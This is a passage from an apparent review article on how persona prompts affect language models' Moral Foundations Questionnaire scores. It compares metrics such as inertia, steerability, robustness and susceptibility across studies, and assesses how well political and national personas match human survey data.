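$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{6} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers that fall on option *k*. If every persona gives the same answer, *H* is 0 and inertia is 1. If all six options are equally common, *H* reaches its maximum of log₂ 6, about 2.58, and inertia is 0.

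For steerability, Lee and colleagues compared the model's answers without a persona (distribution *P*) with its answers under personas (distribution *Q*), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. A low value means the personas hardly changed the answers.

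The table gives averages over the models, calculated from the published figures for each one.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia (7 models) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Steerability (6 models) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

About 90 percent of the answers on care and fairness fell in two adjacent options. More than 90 percent of the personas played by Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave the top rating to the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Answers on the three binding foundations varied much more.

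Care and fairness have the two highest inertia values in all seven models. They have the lowest divergence in only three of the six models listed for steerability, although Lee and colleagues write that this is consistently the case. Loyalty moved less than fairness for Claude 3 Sonnet, purity moved less than fairness for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and authority moved slightly less than care for GPT-4o. The steerability results leave out Llama 3 8B, the model with the lowest inertia.

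That omission matters because low inertia could mean either that a model adapts to each persona or that it answers somewhat at random. Lee and colleagues took one answer per persona at the providers' default settings, so their index can't separate the two. Llama 3 8B is the smallest open model in the study, and its low inertia could come from random answers as easily as from sensitivity to personas.

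The three sets of personas gave almost the same average scores, differing by at most 0.14 points for any one model and foundation. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence of stable tendencies within the models. But all three sets came from the same random generator, so one would expect stable averages whether or not the personas had a strong effect. Even if personas typically shifted a rating by a full point up or down, an average over 200 of them would have a standard error of only about 0.07. Scores also vary less as the number of personas grows, but this is true of averages in general.

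Some of the study's own results show personas having a large effect. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, non-religious personas scored 2.48 for tradition, while religious personas scored between 3.76 (Protestant) and 4.32 (Orthodox Christian). Lee and colleagues express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within groups. The largest gap on tradition between any two religious groups was 1.42, which is very large by the usual standards, while the gap between the sexes was 0.005. Reporting only the largest gap favours attributes with more groups, and religion had eight groups while sex had two, but that could not account for a difference of this size. The models changed their answers when the persona included a fact relevant to the question.

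### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues took their 100 personas from a large published collection of synthetic descriptions. Most are a single line, such as "a fresh business graduate in Pakistan". Each model answered every item ten times as each persona, which took 30,000 requests per model.

The repetition lets them separate two kinds of variation. For persona *p* and item *q*, let *μ*ₚq be the average of the ten ratings and *σ*ₚq their standard deviation. Moral robustness, *R*, is the inverse of the average standard deviation over all personas and items:

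$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}||\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Moral susceptibility, *S*, is the standard deviation of the persona averages on an item, averaged over the items:

$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

where *μ̄*q is the average for item *q* over all personas. A model with high *R* repeats itself when it plays the same character again, and a model with high *S* gives different characters different ratings. A model can have both, and across the 15 models *R* and *S* were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

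*R* ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 was second at 92, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was third at 28. Most of OpenAI's models scored between 10 and 15. An *R* of 108 corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.009 in the ratings. Ten ratings have a standard deviation of 0.32 if nine agree and one is a point off. The average would be 0.009 if this happened for about 3 in every 100 pairs of persona and item, and the ratings for every other pair were identical. An *R* of 3.3 corresponds to an average of 0.30, as if it happened for nearly all pairs.

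*S* varied proportionally much less, from about 0.66 to 1.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most susceptible model, followed by Grok 4 Fast at 0.92. Costa and colleagues name Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another, but the two are effectively tied, at 0.667 and 0.663 with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04.

Costa and colleagues left out the characters for whom a model would not rate every item. The two characters with the most failures were a moose researcher and a designer of language courses that teach pronunciation, and they found nothing in the descriptions to explain this. Leaving characters out could have biased the results if the failures had fallen on offensive characters instead.

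They also give average profiles for three characters, chosen because they shift the scores in different directions:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist who believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
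| Sceptical statistician, wary of misread results | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

A one-sentence prompt about Christmas raised the average purity score by almost 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between most pairs of models in the previous section. The prompt left the care score almost unchanged. The football fan persona gained most on loyalty.

For the statistician, by contrast, all five scores fell by similar amounts, between 0.9 and 1.2 points, so the order of the foundations stayed the same. The models may have given this character lower ratings because a cautious person avoids strong ones, without changing the character's moral priorities. *S* does not distinguish this uniform shift from the traditionalist's change of priorities. Subtracting each persona's average rating before calculating *S* would separate the two.

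### Temperature

*R* depends heavily on temperature. As temperature falls towards zero, the model almost always gives its most likely digit, so the average standard deviation approaches zero and *R* grows without limit. *S* changes much less, because the most likely digit still differs between characters.

Costa and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate both quantities over a range of temperatures for five OpenAI models. The models' order of robustness stayed the same throughout the range. For the smallest models, they also collected 50 answers to each question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the results agreed well with the calculated curves.

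There is no such check for the other developers, and the low values of *R* look odd. The main results use a temperature of 0.1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would choose 4 with a probability of 60 percent and 3 with a probability of 40 percent. At 0.1 it would choose 4 about 98 percent of the time, and the standard deviation would be 0.13. An average of 0.30 would require a model to be almost exactly undecided between neighbouring digits on more than half of all questions, which seems unlikely. A better explanation may be that the temperature setting did not remove all the randomness. Grok 4, for example, reasons before it answers, and differences in the reasoning could lead to different digits. If so, part of the range in *R* reflects how each provider runs its models.

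### How both findings can be true

The invented ratings below show how the same answers can support both conclusions. Eight personas each rate one item on care, one on authority and one on purity.

| Persona | Care | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Army veteran | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Village priest | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Punk musician | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Schoolteacher | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Software developer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
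| Farmer | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistician | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Inertia** | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **Standard deviation of personas** | 0.71 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

Seven of the eight personas choose 4 or 5 on care, so inertia on that item is 0.50, about what Lee and colleagues found. Judged mainly on care, the model seems to resist personas. But the average of the three standard deviations is 1.05, as high as the *S* of the most susceptible model in the study by Costa and colleagues, so by that measure personas seem to move the model a good deal.

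Steerability shows the same pattern. If the model without a persona always rated these items 5, 3 and 1, the divergence would be 0.22 for care and 0.42 for both authority and purity.

The real data have the same pattern. Costa and colleagues report *S* for each foundation separately. Averaged over their 15 models, it is 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness, compared with 0.89 for loyalty, 0.86 for authority and 0.98 for purity. In 13 of the models, both individualizing foundations moved less than any binding one. The exceptions are GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both small models. Llama 4 Scout shows the contrast most clearly, with an *S* of 0.32 for care and 1.04 for purity.

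GPT-4o is the only model in both studies, although the versions may differ:

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Susceptibility | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

In both studies, care and fairness scores moved least, authority scores moved more, and loyalty and purity scores moved most. This agreement is more convincing because the two teams used different personas, answer scales and statistics. The teams disagree mainly about what to emphasize.

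A ceiling effect could explain part of the contrast between the foundations. Without a persona, the average model already scores above 4 on both care and fairness, so a character who cares more than most people can raise either score by less than a point. Scores on the binding foundations start near or below the middle of the scale, so they have more room to rise. The ceiling limits variation among characters who are kinder than average, but care can still fall, as it does by more than a point in the statistician's profile.

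### Differences in personas, answer format and metric

Some of Lee and colleagues' personas are hard to make sense of. One prompt describes a 33-year-old divorced Black Muslim man who was born in Macao, lives in Italy and manages a farm. He has the highest income level and no education beyond early childhood. Such a person could exist, but a model's training data contains little text by or about anyone like him. Most of the details are also weak evidence of how he would judge cruelty or disrespect. Random combinations of attributes may therefore affect the scores less than descriptions of believable people would.

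Many of the one-line personas name a job or hobby with no clear connection to morality, such as an app developer who is a minimalist, while a few strongly imply particular answers, such as a traditionalist or a deeply religious relative. *S* therefore depends on how many personas of each kind the researchers happened to draw. A set made up of priests and punk musicians would raise *S* for every model, so a value of 0.8 is meaningful only for this set of 100.

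The two teams also asked for answers differently. Costa and colleagues had models begin their replies with a digit and used the original wording of both parts of the MFQ-30. Lee and colleagues had models choose a letter from A to F and used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the letter from each reply. One of the researchers checked the extraction by hand for the MFQ-30 and found no errors. By their description, though, the options ran from "Not at all relevant" to "Extremely relevant" even in the second half of the questionnaire, where people normally rate their agreement. A character might call the statement that killing is never right extremely relevant to moral questions without agreeing with it. If the relevance wording pushed ratings towards the top of the scale, it would raise inertia, especially for admirable principles about care and fairness.

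The statistics also differ in whether they account for the order of the options. Entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence ignore it. Inertia is 0.61 if half the personas answer 5 and half answer 4, and it is still 0.61 if half answer 5 and half answer 0, the opposite ends of the scale. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so *S* would differ too. The share of answers in two adjacent options would also distinguish the two cases, so it is a useful addition to the index.

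An inertia index for a whole foundation can also fall because the items differ, even when the personas don't. Suppose every persona strongly agrees that children should learn respect for authority, and none would obey an order it disagreed with. The personas have had no effect, but pooling the two items splits the answers between two options and lowers inertia. *S* avoids this problem because it compares personas on one item at a time. *S* too shows more movement on the binding foundations, so pooling can't be the only reason for the contrast.

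### The item-order test

Lee and colleagues tested whether their results depend on item order. They report scores relative to a model's average rating over all items, so a care score of +0.60 means the model rated care items 0.60 points above its overall average. When they randomized the order, the care score fell from +0.60 to +0.14, and the fairness score changed sign.

Changing the order moved the care score by 0.46. In the main experiment, using a new set of 200 personas never moved any model's care score by more than about 0.07, so chance differences between sets of personas are not a plausible explanation.

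Lee and colleagues nevertheless report a correlation of 0.77 between the original and the random order. The five foundation scores they print for each order correlate at only about 0.49. The 0.77 may come from individual items or a larger set of scores, but the paper does not identify the data behind it or the model that gave the answers, and readers cannot reproduce it from the published results. Neither figure would be strong evidence if it rested on only five scores, because a correlation would then have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

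The original-order scores are also hard to match to any of the models. In the main results, every model scores above zero on fairness and below zero on purity. The original-order scores do not follow this pattern, so they must come from another model, another procedure or an error.

The paper doesn't make clear what the test changed. It introduces the test as varying the order of the answer options, but then describes shuffling the items. Each sample prompt contains only one item, so the order of the items could not matter in that format. The test must therefore have either used a different prompt with many items or shuffled the answer options. Item order could alter the scores because early answers may influence later ones, and option order could alter them through the kind of scale effect that Andersen and Dichas found.

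If the drop in the care score came from a change in the answer options, it need not mean that the models judged differently. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) reaches that conclusion about a related effect, in which models' verdicts on moral dilemmas shift with irrelevant changes to a yes-or-no question. A model that tends to choose late letters, for example, will seem to value care when the last letter means "Extremely relevant". The same tendency would produce high inertia under any persona. The contrast between care and purity still holds, since it appears in both studies and with two answer formats. But the size of the inertia on care is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with the options in both directions.

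### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Costa and colleagues argue that robustness comes mainly from post-training and susceptibility mainly from pre-training.

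Their argument rests on how the models group by developer. The developer accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of *R*, while larger models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Post-training could explain this pattern because it differs between companies. *S* differs less between models and shows no statistically significant grouping by developer. The team attributes this to the models' pre-training on similar text with similar objectives.

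*R* does group by developer, but the grouping doesn't show whether pre-training or post-training is responsible. Each developer does its own pre-training and post-training, and either could affect all its models. How providers run the models also varies by developer, and the oddly high randomness at a temperature of 0.1 suggests that this may matter.

The evidence that developer affects *S* is weaker still. Developer accounts for 54 percent of the variation in *S* (*p* = 0.137), but with 15 models in six groups, chance alone would account for about 36 percent on average. The sample is too small to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one.

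Much of the contrast between the wide range of *R* and the narrow range of *S* also comes from how the researchers express them. The most robust model has 33 times the *R* of the least robust, while the most susceptible has only 1.6 times the *S* of the least susceptible. But *R* is a reciprocal, which exaggerates differences among models whose ratings hardly vary. In rating points, models differ at least as much in susceptibility as in consistency. *S* runs from 0.66 to 1.04, a range of 0.38, while the average standard deviation within a persona runs from 0.01 to 0.31, a range of 0.30.

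Values of *S* might also be similar because all the models read the same 100 descriptions, and some of those characters plainly differ in their moral views. Any model that understands the descriptions will give the football fan a higher loyalty score than the statistician. Similar values of *S* may mean only that all the models can follow a role-play instruction, a skill that post-training strengthens.

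Costa and colleagues suggest more specifically that Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train Claude, gives Claude a more precise idea of how a character with given values would judge. In this method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles. They point out that Claude's *S* of about 0.75 is near the middle of the range, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Claude is consistent because it ignores the persona. But the conjecture remains untested, because the study included only two Claude models and no version trained without the method.

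Lee and colleagues suggest that inertia may come from both pre-training, where the text reflects common norms about harm and fairness, and post-training, where the people who rate responses reinforce those norms. They did not test this explanation.

A direct test would compare a model before and after post-training, with the same personas, items and temperature. Several developers of open models publish both versions, and using token probabilities would remove the sampling problem. If susceptibility comes from pre-training, *S* should already be near its final value before post-training, and if robustness comes from post-training, *R* should rise sharply afterward. Neither team tested a model that had only been pre-trained, though experiments that measure *R* and *S* before and after fine-tuning partly address the question.

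### When resistance to a persona is desirable

Whether a model should change its answers depends on the purpose of the persona. Some researchers use personas to estimate how groups of people would respond to a survey. If the real groups differ in their care scores, a model that gives every persona the same score has failed. But a company that gives its customer service assistant a brusque personality wants to change the assistant's tone, not its concern for users' safety. Lee and colleagues recognize both sides and call for research on making models more morally flexible without making them less safe.

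People also agree more about some foundations than others, so low variation on care is not in itself a failure. Models that play a wide range of Americans should differ less on care and fairness than on the binding foundations, as American liberals and conservatives do. Testing whether the models vary too little would require comparing the spread across personas with the spread across real people who fit the same descriptions. Neither team did this, and it would be impractical for most of the one-line characters because nobody has surveyed groups as narrow as moose researchers. Political and national personas are easier to check because matching human data exist.

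High robustness is a good sign when a persona describes one individual, but it can be a fault when the persona describes a group, such as retired teachers, whose members disagree. A faithful simulation of the group would vary from one answer to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never changes a rating when it plays the same character again, so a researcher who treated ten of its answers as ten respondents would badly underestimate disagreement within the group.

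A character should also keep the same values when irrelevant circumstances change. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which ranks models on this ability, distinguishes desired from undesired dependence on context. A model should express different values when it plays Joan of Arc than when it plays Elvis. But if its Joan is more traditional than its Elvis, that should remain true after a game of chess or with a different conversation partner. Costa and colleagues repeated the same prompt, so *R* does not measure this kind of stability, and a model with an *R* of 108 might still give different ratings after an unrelated conversation.

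*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they gradually drifted back to the way they behave without a persona. Lee and Costa's teams both put a single question immediately after the persona description, when its influence is probably strongest. If moral ratings drift in the same way, the traditionalist's purity score of 4.40 would gradually fall towards the 1.95 that models give without a persona, and *S* would shrink too. Researchers could check for drift during a long interview by repeating some MFQ-30 items at intervals.

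## Can a model answer as liberals, conservatives or people of other countries do?

A persona prompt can change a model's scores a lot without bringing them closer to those of the people it names. In studies that compared models' scores with human data, models told to answer as liberals moved closer to real liberals, but those told to answer as conservatives mostly came no closer to real conservatives, and some moved further away. Models given a nationality matched people from some countries but not others, and much of that pattern probably depends on how high a model's ratings are in general.

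### Early experiments

Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2022) was an early attempt to make language models argue about morality as members of a political group. Simmons gave models short scenarios and a political identity, then asked them to say whether an action was justifiable and defend the answer. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* that the arguments relied more on the foundations associated with the identity in the prompt. The models had evidently learned in which direction liberals and conservatives differ. Checking whether they also get the size of the difference right requires human scores.

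In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues made that comparison with the MFQ-30. They tested Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sent each item 50 times in its own prompt and kept the most common rating. Every prompt also contained an example with a randomly chosen rating, such as "The sky is blue" labeled "very relevant". The temperature was 0, so almost nothing else changed between repetitions. On the first ten questions, the ratings from DaVinci2, one of the GPT-3 versions, had standard deviations between 0.45 and 1.17, so an irrelevant example could evidently shift a rating by about a point.

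The human scores came from three older samples: 1,613 anonymous visitors to an academic website, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Korean students. All had described their own politics, so each sample provides average scores for liberals, moderates and conservatives. The distance between a model and a group is the sum of the absolute differences on the five foundations:

$$D = \sum_{f=1}^{5} |m_f - h_f|$$

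where *m* is the model's score on foundation *f* and *h* is the group's average. Dividing *D* by five gives the average gap per foundation.

Without a persona, DaVinci2 scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority, but its five scores were fairly close together. Its scores were nearest to those of the anonymous conservatives, with an average gap of 0.25 points, and furthest from those of American liberals, with a gap of 0.97. PaLM and the two smaller versions of GPT-3 were also nearest to a conservative group, though PaLM was almost as near to Korean moderates. DaVinci3, which OpenAI is thought to have trained further on human feedback, was nearest to Korean moderates.

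Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had a slight conservative bias. A simpler explanation is that conservatives give the five foundations fairly similar weight, so a model that barely distinguishes between the items will have a similarly flat profile and look conservative. The result has not carried over to later models. Most of those that Kirgis tested leaned towards care and fairness, which he describes as traditionally liberal concerns.

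The team also placed 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire to test whether unrelated text would change the profile. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall.

### Liberal and conservative prompts

Abdulhai and colleagues then told DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal, moderate or conservative. In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024), Münker did much the same with 12 open models of 7 to 176 billion parameters. He collected 50 completed questionnaires for each combination of model and persona, 2,400 in all, and compared them with the same three human samples. An earlier version, *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment* (2024), covers only seven models but also reports how far their answers were from the human samples without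 a persona, so readers can tell whether the persona helped.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's Llama. They used only statements that respondents agree or disagree with on a six-point scale, and compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a 2009 study.

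The table shows the average gap per foundation between the models and the group named in the prompt, calculated from the published results.

| Models and human sample | Gap to liberals, no persona | Gap to liberals, liberal prompt | Gap to conservatives, no persona | Gap to conservatives, conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci2, anonymous (Abdulhai and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
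| DaVinci2, Americans | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DaVinci2, South Koreans | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Seven open models, anonymous (Münker) | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Seven open models, Americans | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Seven open models, South Koreans | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Four chat models, 2009 sample (Smith-Vaniz and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The liberal prompt reduced the gap by more than a third in every row. The conservative prompt never reduced it by more than about a tenth, and for DaVinci2 it doubled the gap to the anonymous conservatives. Moderate prompts helped in most comparisons, so political labels do have an effect. The last row looks better than the others partly because Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled the answers of their four models before comparing them with people, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

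In all seven rows, the models without a persona were already closer to conservatives than to liberals, so the liberal prompt had more room to improve the match. The conservative prompt does better when the test is which group the model's answers are nearest to. With that prompt, DaVinci2 was nearest to conservatives in all three samples. With the liberal prompt, it was nearest to liberals only in the Korean sample, and nearest to moderates in the other two. A model can therefore be nearest to the intended group even when its answers are more extreme than that group's.

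Abdulhai and colleagues found that a conservative prompt lowered DaVinci2's fairness score, although real conservatives care a good deal about fairness. They suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

In the later models, the conservative prompt seems instead to produce high ratings on everything. With this prompt, the four chat models scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than human conservatives on all five foundations, with the largest gaps on care and loyalty. The same appears to be true of at least five of Münker's 12 models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B. These five models' distances to the nine human groups differ by exactly the amounts expected if the conservative persona scored above every group on every foundation.

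Such a model may be portraying conservatives as people with strong moral feelings of all kinds, or it may agree more readily when it plays one. The MFQ-30 cannot rule out the second explanation because it has no reverse-scored items. Münker's prompt could also have raised the scores, because it describes a scale from 0 to 5 but tells the model to answer with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which discourages strong disagreement.

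Smith-Vaniz and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that their human sample contained far fewer conservatives than liberals. But sample size cannot explain errors of half a point or more, because an average over 500 people is accurate to within a few hundredths of a point. The age of the data is a better objection, since what it means to call oneself a conservative may have changed since 2009, and models learned mostly from later text.

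### Invented biographies

Users rarely tell a chatbot their politics, but they may mention their age, job or religion. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues therefore wrote 28 short biographies, half of liberals and half of conservatives, using survey data on the traits that go with each ideology in the United States. The conservatives include a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in a small town in Iowa, and the liberals include a 24-year-old atheist who makes digital art in Vancouver.

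The gap between a model's conservative and liberal answers is more informative here than the scores themselves, because a general tendency to agree does not affect it. The gap is also the same whether the scale runs from 1 to 6, as the paper describes, or from 0 to 5, as in the printed prompt. The table gives the conservative average minus the liberal average, calculated from the published differences.

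| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.55 | −0.67 | +0.29 | +0.82 | +1.04 |
| Models told only the ideology | +0.03 | −0.14 | +0.89 | +1.55 | +1.50 |
| Models given biographies | −0.28 | −0.32 | +1.58 | +2.74 | +2.57 |

The models exaggerated political differences on the binding foundations and understated them on the individualizing ones. Models given biographies put conservatives 2.7 points above liberals on authority, more than three times the human difference, and made the differences on care and fairness too small. Models told only the ideology showed almost no difference on care and fairness.

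Most of the exaggeration was in the conservative characters. They scored about 1.4 points above real conservatives on both authority and purity. The liberal characters scored 0.5 points below real liberals on authority and within 0.3 points of them on every other foundation.

The choice of characters may explain part of this. Several biographies combine seven or more traits typical of one side, and few real people fit a type so well. The human averages include lukewarm conservatives and conservatives who live in cities, so a group of archetypes should score somewhat more extremely. A fairer comparison would give the model each survey respondent's actual attributes and compare its answers with that person's.

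### Donations under different prompts

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether prompts that change DaVinci2's scores affect its behavior. For each foundation, they tried several one-sentence descriptions and kept the one that most raised that foundation's score relative to the other foundations' scores. They could not find a description that raised fairness without also raising care. They then had the model talk with a fundraiser for Save the Children, who offered a choice of five donation amounts from $10 to $250, and repeated the conversation 20 times per prompt.

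| Prompt | What it was meant to produce | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | loyalty | $144.87 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." | purity | $112.45 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | fairness | $108.07 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." | authority | $97.71 |
| "You are politically liberal." | liberal | $95.86 |
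| None | | $92.66 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." | care | $88.09 |
| "You are politically moderate." | moderate | $79.36 |
| "You are politically conservative." | conservative | $23.93 |

The care prompt produced donations 39 percent smaller than the loyalty prompt did. The conservative average is so low because the model usually refused to donate.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that differences in foundation scores correspond to differences in behaviour. The experiment shows less than that, because each sentence could have affected the donation directly. For example, someone willing to die for their country sounds generous, whatever their loyalty score. The experiment used only one sentence per foundation, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the wording. To support the conclusion, several sentences that produce the same profile would also have to produce similar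 donations.

The result represents conservatives poorly. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which American conservatives gave more to charity than liberals did. The prompts for loyalty and authority, which conservatives value more than liberals do, also produced donations four to six times as large as the word "conservative" did. That word must therefore have had associations for the model that the foundation scores do not capture.

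### National personas

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to six open models and told them to answer as people from each of the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' data. The multilingual experiments described earlier did not vary nationality in the prompt. Each model again completed 50 questionnaires per country.

| | Average distance | Closest country | Furthest country |
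|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | Belgium (0.36) | Japan (1.92) |
| Mistral 123B | 1.04 | Morocco (0.34) | Japan (2.82) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.14 | South Africa (0.53) | Japan (3.19) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | Egypt (0.62) | Japan (3.84) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.01 | Nigeria (1.19) | Japan (4.34) |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | Japan (1.71) | Egypt (4.79) |

Münker describes these distances as mean absolute differences, but they cannot be averages per foundation because some exceed 4, the largest possible difference between two scores on a scale from 1 to 5. They may be sums over the six foundations, in which case Llama 3.3 70B missed the Japanese averages by an average of about 0.7 points per foundation. The ranking of models and countries holds either way. Larger models were not reliably better, since the smaller Qwen and Llama models both did better than the larger ones.

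Five of the six models were furthest from Japan, where human care scores are lowest. The sixth, Mistral 7B, was closest to Japan and furthest from Egypt, where human care scores are highest. One would expect this if each model had its own general level of agreement that hardly changed with the nationality in the prompt. Models with high ratings would fit countries where people rate the items highly, and a model with low ratings would fit Japan by coincidence.

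Münker's figures give little support to his conclusion that the models represent Western countries better than others. The average distance over all six models was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, and the best-matched country was South Africa. Japan is an exception among non-Western countries. His study of political personas has a similar weakness. It reports a distance of 0.81 to Americans and 0.86 to South Koreans, a small difference that is reversed for some personas. For instance, when Llama 2 70B answered as a liberal, it was closer to South Korean liberals than to American ones.

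Münker also tested, item by item, whether a model's ratings differed significantly between countries. Mistral 7B's ratings differed on 2 of the 36 items, Llama 3.1 8B's on 21, and Qwen 2.5 7B's on 34. Münker writes that most ratings did not differ significantly, but that is true only of Mistral. Even a significant difference is weak evidence of accuracy. When a model gives almost the same rating 50 times, a difference of a tenth of a point between two countries can be significant, and it may be in the wrong direction.

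### Exaggerated differences and missing variation

A simulated group can have the wrong average, too little variation among its members, or both. Suppose real liberals average 2.0 on authority and real conservatives 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen liberal will score higher than a randomly chosen conservative about one time in five. Now suppose a model's simulated liberals average 1.5 and its simulated conservatives 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The difference between the averages has more than doubled, and practically no simulated liberal values authority more than any simulated conservative.

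There is good evidence that models exaggerate political differences when they answer as American liberals or conservatives. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found this on all three binding foundations, and DaVinci2's low fairness score under the conservative prompt is an older example. Models seem to understate the differences between countries. Münker reports that the scores of Llama 3.1 8B varied less between countries than people's do, particularly on loyalty and authority, where the human differences are large. This may be because American text often contrasts liberals with conservatives but seldom contrasts the moral views of, for example, Colombians and Kenyans.

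None of these studies directly compared the spread of answers within a simulated group with the spread within the real one, so the evidence for missing variation is indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues give standard deviations for the first ten items, and five of those for DaVinci3 are zero. They acknowledge that answers from models trained with human feedback are distributed very differently from human answers. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report that some of their models, especially the smaller ones, hardly varied their answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, Münker could not run his test on 13 of the 36 items. In the text he attributes this to identical answers, but in a note to the table he attributes it to a lack of valid answers. Only identical answers would be evidence of missing variation.

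More variation between repetitions would not by itself make a simulated group realistic. In Münker's political study, the average variance between repetitions was 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for liberals, 0.24 for conservatives and 0.37 for moderates. He treats low variance as a sign of a stable portrayal, but adds that nobody has established how much variance would be human-like. Raising the temperature would increase the variance, but the added noise would not reproduce the patterns in human disagreement, such as conservatives who score high on purity also being more likely to be religious.

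### From moral values to political positions

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, reversed the usual procedure by giving models a moral outlook and measuring the politics that followed. For each foundation, they described someone who agreed with all six of its MFQ-30 items or rejected all six. The model then answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The test scores people from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The 12 models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families.

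The table shows how far the average model's political answers moved when the moral answers endorsed a foundation instead of rejecting it. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarianism. In the first version, the moral answers were the model's own. In the second, they were a voter's, and the model acted as a political strategist choosing the positions most likely to appeal to that voter.

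| | Economic, own answers | Social, own answers | Economic, strategist | Social, strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | +1.91 | +8.34 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | +3.64 | +9.28 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | +1.15 | +7.09 |

Care and fairness moved models to the left, and the binding foundations moved them towards authoritarianism, which matches American politics. The models agreed most closely on authority and less on care. Acting as a strategist increased every shift, which suggests that models use a stronger stereotype when they have to guess what will please someone than when they answer for themselves. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its positions least and the 32-billion-parameter model changed them most.

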